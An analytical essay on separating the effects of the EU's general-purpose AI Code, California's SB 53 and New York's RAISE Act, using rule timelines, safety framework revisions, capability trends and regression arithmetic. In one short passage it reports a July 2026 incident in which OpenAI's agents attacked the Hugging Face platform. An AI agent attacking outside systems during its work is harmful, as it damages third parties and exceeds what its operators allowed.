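# Can the effects of the 2025 frontier AI rules be told apart?

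## Which rules made up the 2025 wave, and when does each one bind?

Frontier AI rules are laws and codes that put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three such rules appeared in 2025. The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December. All three deal with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. They also rely on safety frameworks, which the major developers already had. In a safety framework, a company sets out how it assesses and limits such risks from its models.

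Because the three rules cover much the same few companies, it is hard to say what any one of them has changed. Suppose a developer that sells its models in Europe and the United States publishes a stricter safety framework in November 2025, with lower thresholds for extra safeguards and a promise of outside testing before each major release. Several explanations would fit that date. The company could be following the Code, which it signed that summer, preparing for SB 53, which would take effect within weeks, or preparing in case the governor signed the New York bill. It may also have recently trained a model that alarmed its own testers, or copied a competitor.

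The effect of a rule is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the rule (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, usually from the company's own past or from similar companies the rule doesn't cover. The estimate goes wrong when there is a confounder, which is something other than the rule that affects the outcome and varies with the rule, so that observers can mistake its effect for the rule's. The alarming new model is a confounder if it arrived in the same months as the Code and would have led to a stricter framework anyway. The other rules are confounders too, so anyone measuring the effect of SB 53 or the Code has to separate it from the effect of the other.

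Without any of the 2025 rules, the major developers would still have had safety frameworks. New York's legislators wrote in the 2026 amendment of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, that these developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice voluntarily. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as putting into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made around the Seoul AI summit of 2024. These companies would presumably have gone on revising their frameworks, but nobody knows what the November 2025 version would have contained.

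### The EU's Code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Code is voluntary and is one accepted way for a provider to show that it meets those duties. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here, concerns only the few that make the most advanced models.

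Training compute determines who those few are. According to a reference note by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, the AI Act's safety duties apply to a company that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model for the EU market. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total number of these steps is the usual measure of training compute. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these rules, can exempt a model above the threshold or bring in one below it.

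A signatory of the Safety and Security chapter must write a safety framework, share it with the AI Office and carry it out. Before placing a model on the EU market, it must also submit a report covering the model's tests, its safeguards and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must test new models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The signatory must also set a goal for protecting its models against theft, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The risks in scope are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

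Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice, and that signatories would still have to meet the AI Act's own obligations from 2 August. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and that Meta had declined.

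The list has since changed. One copy of the European Commission's page had 28 names, and a later copy has 21. Eight names dropped out and one, AI Studio Delta, joined. None of the nine is a major developer, so the changes hardly matter for a study of frontier developers. The 20 names in both copies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Fastweb and Open Hippo.

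xAI stands apart on the Commission's page because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its support was grudging: in a statement that The Decoder added to *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI accepted that part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Google signed with warnings of its own about the AI Act. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company welcomed the rules, though it does tell us which yardstick the AI Office will use.

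The AI Act binds Meta as well as the companies that signed the Code, so comparing Meta with the signatories contrasts two ways of complying with one law, rather than companies with and without the rule. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), an earlier version of METR's note, quotes the Commission's guidelines on providers that stay outside the Code. The Commission expects these providers to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. So even a company that refuses to sign has a reason to compare its practices closely with the Code.

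### California's SB 53

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Wiener that was stricter than SB 53, and convened experts to advise on a replacement. They delivered their final report on 17 June 2025. On 9 July, one day before the Commission published the Code, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The bill kept its existing whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster.

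SB 53 sorts companies by compute and then by revenue. A frontier developer has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. For example, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sold it in the EU would have safety duties there but none under SB 53. A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations but had revenue of $200 million a year would have to file incident reports and publish a short report on each model under SB 53, but would not need a safety framework. A company above both the compute and revenue thresholds would have all of these duties, including the safety framework.

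According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For each new frontier model, it must also produce a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

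A "catastrophic" risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

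The committee called this a very light-touch approach, which is right in the sense that the law requires developers to explain what they do but sets no safety standard. But as METR points out, the commitments in a published framework are legally binding under SB 53, and a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The same committee had approved an earlier version of SB 53. To meet objections, amendments dated 5 September raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Any claim that a company "responded to SB 53" in the summer of 2025 therefore has to specify which version of the bill it means. Anthropic's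 support for the bill further complicates such claims, because a company that backs a disclosure law may well have intended to make many of the disclosures anyway.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature acted before California's, but its law will take effect a year after California's. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to the bill record at Open States, but the bill didn't reach the governor until 9 December. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Axios, in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), noted that President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws a week earlier, so the law's future was in some doubt when Hochul signed it.

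The June text was much tougher than SB 53. The New York State Senate's copy of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million on computing for its frontier models. It forbids these developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allows penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

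A replacement for that text will bind developers in 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed the act on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it the following year. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the article and replaces it with one that closely tracks SB 53. It sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold at $500 million, and it drops the deployment ban. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. New York kept some features of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new supervisory office within the Department of Financial Services. The act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a company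 based in San Francisco can still be covered.

Companies could learn most of this before March. The New York State Senate's announcement *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), issued on the day of the signing, describes the 72-hour limit, the new office and the $3 million penalty. Hochul's announcement, which EIN Presswire carried as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, describes the law as building on California's framework. If New York based its final text on California's, the two laws were not independent, and some of the RAISE Act's effects may be indirect effects of SB 53.

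Under the original bill, the act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. It became law on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that moved the start to 1 January 2027. Read literally, the tougher original text seems to have been in force for about a week. Probably no developer planned around it, since Kodama and Chen were already telling lab staff in January 2026 that the act would start on 1 January 2027.

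By November 2026 New York was preparing to apply the law. The state had opened a registration portal for large developers, and on 17 November its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's guide *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has enacted a fourth law of this kind, SB 315, which also starts in 2027.

### Three kinds of date

A rule has at least three dates: adoption, when an authority enacts or publishes it; application, when its duties begin; and enforcement, when an authority can first penalise a breach. For the two state laws, duties and penalties start together. In the EU, duties apply from 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market. These dates come from the Commission's announcement of the Code, which the European Office of Cyprus reposted as *General-Purpose AI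 Code of Practice now available*.

| Date | Rule | Event | Kind of date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | RAISE Act | Both chambers pass the original bill | Step towards adoption | Open States |
| 9 July 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener expands the bill into a transparency law | Step towards adoption | Senator Scott Wiener |
| 10 July 2025 | The Code | The Commission publishes the final text | Adoption | European Commission |
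| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Application | European Office of Cyprus |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs | Adoption | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 19 December 2025 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs, on condition of amendments | Adoption | New York State Senate |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | Duties begin | Application and enforcement | METR |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act | Hochul signs the amended text | Adoption of the final version | Cooley |
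| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The AI Office can enforce the duties for new models | Enforcement | European Office of Cyprus |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | Duties begin | Application and enforcement | New York State Senate |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | The AI Office can enforce the duties for older models | Enforcement | European Office of Cyprus |

Five of the six events in 2025 were steps in producing texts. Only the EU duties began to apply that year, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. No authority could fine a frontier developer for breaching any of the three rules until 1 January 2026, when California's penalties took effect.

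The order of the rules also depends on which date is used. The Code was the first to reach final adoption, followed by SB 53 and then the RAISE Act. But SB 53 became enforceable first, seven months before the EU duties, which had already applied for five months by then. A study of when frontier regulation started will compare the wrong months if it uses the wrong column. The EU duties started 23 days after the Code was published, while the gap between signature and start is 94 days for SB 53 and a little over a year for the RAISE Act.

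In November 2025, the AI Act was the only one of the three rules that imposed legal duties on the imagined developer, and penalties for neglecting them were still nine months away. The developer knew SB 53's final text and start date. It knew much less about New York's bill, which Hochul could still sign, veto or negotiate changes to. If one of the three rules did lead the company to tighten its framework, the company was either complying with duties that nobody could yet enforce or anticipating a rule that had not yet taken effect. The document's date is consistent with both explanations.

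## What else changed at frontier AI developers in the same months?

The major developers were already revising their safety frameworks when the Commission published the Code, and their models grew more capable throughout the period. Either change could have led a company to tighten its safeguards in late 2025, even without a new law. Meanwhile, the US federal government was campaigning against state AI laws, which gave companies a reason to do less.

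### Safety frameworks, February 2025 to July 2026

Much of the publishing in early 2025 stems from a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish protocols for evaluating and limiting severe risks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The original sixteen included all seven developers in the table below. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025.

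Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first ones between 3 and 10 February 2025, just in time for the Seoul deadline, and Google DeepMind published a second version in the same week. The Code was still a draft then, and SB 53 did not yet require developers to have a framework.

The dates in the table come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and dates them from the companies' own pages and Internet Archive captures.

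| Date | Developer | Document | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | First framework |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Replaces the version of May 2024 |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | First framework |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | First framework, with no later version in Zhu's collection |
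| 10 and 20 February 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework | Two drafts |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | Update with a numbered list of changes |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Replaces the beta of December 2023 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Update with a marked-up comparison |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework | Replaces the drafts |
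| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Third version |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework 1 | New document alongside the scaling policy |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Replaces the August document |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | First labelled revision |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Rewrite that drops the unilateral promise to pause |
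| 2 March 2026 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework 1.1 | Revised risk tiers |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | Update with a marked-up comparison |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Replaces the Frontier AI Framework |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Update with a list of changes |
| 29 April and 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and 3.3 | Updates with marked-up comparisons |
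| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | New document alongside the Preparedness Framework |
| 8 June 2026 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework 1.2 | Two revised thresholds |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Second version |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Update with a marked-up comparison |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework 2 | One revised threshold and small wording changes |

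All seven companies had at least a draft framework five months before the Commission published the Code. The table lists nine versions, including drafts, from the first half of 2025, four from the second half and thirteen from the first seven months of 2026. The rise in 2026 mostly reflects Anthropic, which had started to publish small updates often and produced eight of the thirteen versions, although it also coincided with the start of SB 53's duties that January.

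The table isn't complete. It leaves out two other Anthropic documents, a policy on reporting noncompliance and a safety roadmap, which the company published and then updated between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu also found nine files, across all twelve developers, that the companies had replaced without a new version number. In one of them, from March 2025, Meta narrowed the range of models its framework covers.

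### How fast capability rose

The best-known measure of capability growth is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it times skilled people on many of the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The prediction comes from a curve that METR fits to each model's results:

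p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases.

When METR (2026) released its current task suite in January, it estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It also estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

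The EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect 152 days later, on 1 January 2026. On METR's fastest published trend, the length of tasks that leading models can handle doubles every 89 days, so it would have grown by a factor of about 3.3 (2^(152/89)) between those dates.

Other estimates are slower. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, but noted that growth may have sped up since 2024. Writing in August, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for 2025 alone at around 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The table applies each rate to the same 152 days, and to the 94 days between Newsom signing SB 53 and the law taking effect.

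| Doubling time | Source and period | Growth over 94 days | Growth over 152 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 135 days | Greenblatt, January to August 2025 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

Individual models scatter widely around these trend lines. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, about three and a half months, the measured horizon rose only by half, while on the 89-day trend it would have more than doubled. METR's confidence intervals for the two models (117 to 480 minutes and 170 to 729 minutes) overlap for most of their length, so the comparison is weak evidence about the pace in those months.

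The January figures also contain an error, which METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve a little too flat and lengthened the strongest models' 50% horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). The 89-day figure is therefore probably somewhat too short. If the correction cut the later of two models' horizons by the full 20% and left the earlier one unchanged, growth of 3.3 times would shrink to about 2.6 times.

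A bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR also had few tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the leading models were passing through in 2025. The blog post *how to game the metr plot* counted only 14.

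When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate fell to a little over 7 hours when METR left out publicly available tasks. Journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR called the task suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Since May 2026, a notice on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

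Uncertainty in the human completion times affects growth rates less than the horizons themselves, and the arithmetic above uses only growth rates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Changing the 89-day doubling time by 10% either way would give growth of about 2.9 to 3.7 times over the 152 days. The choice of tasks matters more. METR's previous suite gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which would mean growth of 2.6 times over the 152 days.

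The research organisation Epoch AI measures capability differently, with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Over 152 days, these rates amount to 5.8 and 6.8 points. Index points can't be converted into multiples of task length, but both measures grew steadily over the period when the rules arrived.

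AI capabilities may also have started to advance faster. METR investigated AI-assisted research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi reports this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that the case for a general acceleration is much weaker if one looks only at released models. If the acceleration is real, it began between the signing of SB 53 and its start date, which makes the law's effects especially hard to separate from those of faster progress.

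### How capability can pass for a rule's effect

Under a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and measures to stop the model from helping with such weapons.

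OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's framework applies that level to models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and requires robust safeguards before release. OpenAI, like Anthropic, described the decision as a precaution.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent seven days after the Commission published the Code and sixteen days before the EU duties began. Since April, OpenAI's framework had required stronger safeguards for any sufficiently capable model, regardless of the Code. A study comparing OpenAI's safeguards in June and August 2025 would find a clear improvement and might wrongly credit the Code with it.

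The rules have since come to cover the same thresholds, which makes the question harder to answer. As METR points out in its comparison of the frameworks, the Code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds in their frameworks and to follow those frameworks. A company that adds safeguards in 2026 after a model crosses a threshold is both keeping an old promise and obeying the law. The law has changed the company's behaviour only if it would otherwise have broken or weakened the promise.

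More capable models also change the risk that a rule is supposed to reduce. As a made-up example, suppose a rule halves the share of misuse attempts that succeed, while better models lead to three times as many serious attempts. Successful misuse then rises by 50%, so the rule looks useless or harmful, even though it would have tripled without the rule.

The companies also change the standards they measure themselves against. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in its compliance framework on 2 March 2026 to reflect its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Although Anthropic made this change to a compliance document two months after SB 53 took effect, the reason it gave was about its models and the threats they pose.

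More capable models can also cause incidents that lead a company to change its practices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that recorded staff time on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after OpenAI responded to the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few weeks after the incident, on 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU duties for new models. Without OpenAI's explanation, the start of enforcement would seem a likely cause of the faster growth.

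Legislators also respond to advances in AI capabilities. Newsom's expert advisers wrote in their final report in June 2025 that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since their March draft. Wiener drew on their work when he expanded SB 53 three weeks later. If the same worrying test results lead a company to add safeguards and a legislature to pass a law, the safeguards and the law will appear together even if the law had no effect.

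### Why a study can't simply adjust for capability

Researchers usually handle a confounder by measuring it and adjusting for it, in effect comparing cases with the same capability before and after the rule. This works badly when capability rises almost in step with the calendar. In a simple example, observations are evenly spaced over a year, the rule starts at the midpoint, and capability rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A variable that is 0 before the rule and 1 after it then has a correlation of about 0.87 with capability on that scale. A researcher would need roughly four times as many observations to estimate the rule's effect as precisely as if the rule and capability were unrelated.

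Those observations don't exist, since the table has only seven developers and each releases a handful of major models a year. A longer window would add some, but the correlation would stay the same as long as growth stayed steady and the rule still started in the middle of the window. Comparing companies on the same date helps a little, because some developers' models lag behind others', but laggards and leaders also differ in size, staff and attitude to regulation.

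The available measures of capability are also noisy. METR estimates that its choice of tasks often makes its results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and one of the method's main authors cautioned in a note from METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the horizons. Adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of the confounding, and the rest remains in the estimate of the rule's effect. METR's tracker also covers only public models, and not all of them, but a company may tighten its safeguards because of a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

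Even with a perfect measure of capability, a rule's effects would be hard to separate from those of capability growth, because the rule might affect capability itself. For example, a signatory might delay a release to finish the safety report that the Code requires beforehand. At METR's 89-day doubling time, a 60-day delay would leave the best available model with a horizon about 37% shorter than without the delay. At a 196-day doubling time, the horizon would be about 19% shorter.

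Comparing models of equal capability would hide the delay that the rule caused. But a researcher who didn't account for capability would attribute to the rule every safeguard that a better model triggered. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whether to count the delay as part of the rule's effect. Ideally, they would also measure capability before release, which outsiders can rarely do.

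### Federal pressure against state laws

The US federal government spent much of 2025 trying to stop state AI laws. On 22 May, the day Anthropic activated ASL-3, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, and eight days later Wiener announced the expanded SB 53. While the moratorium was pending, developers had some reason to expect that California and New York would never be able to enforce a frontier AI law.

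The threat to state AI laws returned on 11 December, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. But a company deciding in December how much to spend on compliance had to consider that a court might strike the law down.

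This pressure tends to make a rule look less effective than it is, whereas rising capability tends to make it look more effective. If developers barely responded to SB 53 in its first months, the law may have been weak, or they may have been waiting to see whether it would survive. The federal moves targeted state laws but not the EU's duties, so a company could have put more effort into the Code than into SB 53 because it expected the Code to last, even if it thought the two equally demanding.

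## Why does close timing make the rules' effects hard to tell apart?

The effects of the Code and SB 53 are hard to separate because the duties under the two rules reached the same companies only five months apart. This would be true even if researchers could measure capability perfectly and the federal campaign against state AI laws had never happened.

### One developer in one month

Y_it = a_i + m_t + b_C·C_it + b_S·S_it + b_R·R_it + k·K_it + e_it

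Here i stands for a developer and t for a month. The other symbols are:

- Y_it is the outcome, for example how many items on a 20-item safety checklist the developer's published documents cover that month.
- a_i is a fixed term for the developer. It captures whatever sets the company apart in every month, such as an unusually cautious management.
- m_t is a term for the month. It captures whatever moves all developers alike, such as news of a serious incident.
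- C_it, S_it and R_it are indicators for the Code (together with the EU duties behind it), SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Each is 1 if the rule applies to the developer that month and 0 if it doesn't.
- b_C, b_S and b_R are the effects of the three rules on the outcome.
- K_it is the capability of the developer's best model, and k is the change in the outcome for each unit of capability.
- e_it is noise, meaning everything else.

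The RAISE Act's duties start in 2027, so R_it is zero until then and its term drops out. The equation assumes that developers respond in the month when a rule's duties begin, which is doubtful but keeps the example simple.

Researchers often use equations like this to study laws that only some US states adopt. They estimate the month terms from the states without the law, where the outcome changed for other reasons. Any extra change in the adopting states is the estimated effect of the law.

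The frontier rules allow no such comparison among the major developers. The EU duties began for all of them in August 2025, whether or not they had signed the Code, so C_it switches from 0 to 1 for every company in the same month. Suppose every developer covers three more checklist items from August on. A researcher can fit that rise exactly by setting the Code's effect to 3 and leaving the month terms flat. An effect of 0 fits just as well if every month term from August on is 3 higher, and so does an effect of 10 if those month terms are 7 lower. The data therefore can't separate the Code's effect from the month terms, and adding more developers doesn't help if they all switch together.

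De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) give the general version of this equation, for any number of policies, in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*. They assume that no policy indicator is collinear with the other terms, meaning that none equals a linear combination of them. A rule that starts everywhere in the same month violates this assumption because its indicator is the sum of the month indicators from the month it began onward.

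The joint effect of the rules has the same problem. If developers cover six more items in early 2026 than in early 2025, the month terms can account for all six. Measuring capability could let a researcher estimate k, because developers differ in capability within a month, but the month terms would still absorb any rise that all developers share.

To get any estimate, researchers have to restrict the month terms, usually by assuming that the outcome would have followed a smooth trend without the rules. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, an interrupted time series, as an option for policies that leave no comparison group, such as a federal law that covers every state at once. The researcher fits a line to the months before the policy and looks for a jump or a change of slope afterwards. The method is valid only if the old level and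 trend would have continued without the policy, which nobody can observe.

### Eighteen months with two rules

The months from January 2025 to June 2026 fall into three periods:

| Months | Dates | Code | SB 53 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | January to July 2025 | 0 | 0 | Month 4 |
| 8 to 12 | August to December 2025 | 1 | 0 | Month 10 |
| 13 to 18 | January to June 2026 | 1 | 1 | Month 15.5 |

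Only five months have one rule without the other, and no month has SB 53 without the Code.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers cover 8 checklist items on average in the first period, 11 in the next and 14 in the last. If there was no underlying trend, each rule added three items. But disclosure may have been rising anyway, so the researcher has to subtract that trend from each difference in averages. For the Code, this means subtracting six months of trend, because the midpoints of the first two periods are six months apart. For SB 53, it means subtracting five and a half months.

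| Trend without the rules | Effect of the Code | Effect of SB 53 | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 items a month | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 items a month | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same three averages fit two effective rules or two nearly useless ones, depending on a trend of half an item a month.

With a straight-line trend, the researcher can estimate the slope only from changes within each period, because the rules could explain any shift between periods. The estimate is more precise when the sum of the months' squared distances from their midpoint is larger. Within the three periods, these sums are 28, 10 and 17.5, for a total of 55.5. Across all 18 months, the sum would be 484.5, almost nine times as much.

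The rest is arithmetic. Let σ² be the variance of the monthly noise for one developer, with noise independent from month to month. The variance of the Code's estimated effect then has one part for each of the two averages and one for the slope:

σ² × (1/7 + 1/5 + 6²/55.5) = 0.99σ²

If the Code's timing were unrelated to both SB 53 and the trend, the variance would be σ² / [18 × (11/18) × (7/18)], or about 0.23σ², because the Code is in effect for 11 of the 18 months. Dividing 0.99 by 0.23 (using unrounded figures) gives a variance inflation of about 4.2.

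For SB 53, the variance is

σ² × (1/5 + 1/6 + 5.5²/55.5) = 0.91σ²

against 0.25σ² if its timing were unrelated to the Code and the trend, an inflation of about 3.6. Standard errors (the square roots of these variances) are roughly twice as large as they would otherwise be, so a real effect has to be about twice as big to stand out from the noise.

These figures depend heavily on how much freedom the researcher gives the trend:

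| Terms for time in the equation | Variance inflation, Code | Variance inflation, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight line | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Curve (quadratic) | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Separate term for each quarter | 6.4 | Impossible to estimate |
| Separate term for each month | Impossible to estimate | Impossible to estimate |

Without any time terms, the overlap between the two rules reduces precision fairly little. Most of the loss in precision comes from also estimating a trend. With quarterly terms, SB 53's effect can't be estimated because the law took effect on 1 January, the first day of a quarter, and the Code's estimate depends on comparing July 2025 with August and September. With a separate term for every month, neither effect could be estimated even with unlimited data on these developers.

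A straight-line trend is therefore a strong assumption, and the inflation figures don't include the error that results if it is wrong. If capability sped up in October 2025, as METR's estimate suggests, the true trend may well have changed slope between the two start dates. A researcher who fits a straight line could then mistake part of that change for an effect of either rule.

### Why measuring more often doesn't help

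Collecting data more often would not solve the timing problem, because each rule would still start only once and the Code-only period would still last five months. Checking the developers' documents every day would turn 18 observations per company into 546, but with a straight-line trend, the variance inflation would still be about 4.2 for the Code and 3.6 for SB 53.

The additional observations also add little information. A safety framework that covers 12 items on Monday will almost certainly cover 12 on Tuesday. Suppose a developer's departure from its usual level shrinks by a fifth each month, so that results one month apart have a correlation of 0.8. Eighteen monthly observations would then estimate the developer's average level about as precisely as 2.6 independent ones, and 546 daily observations about as precisely as 2.7.

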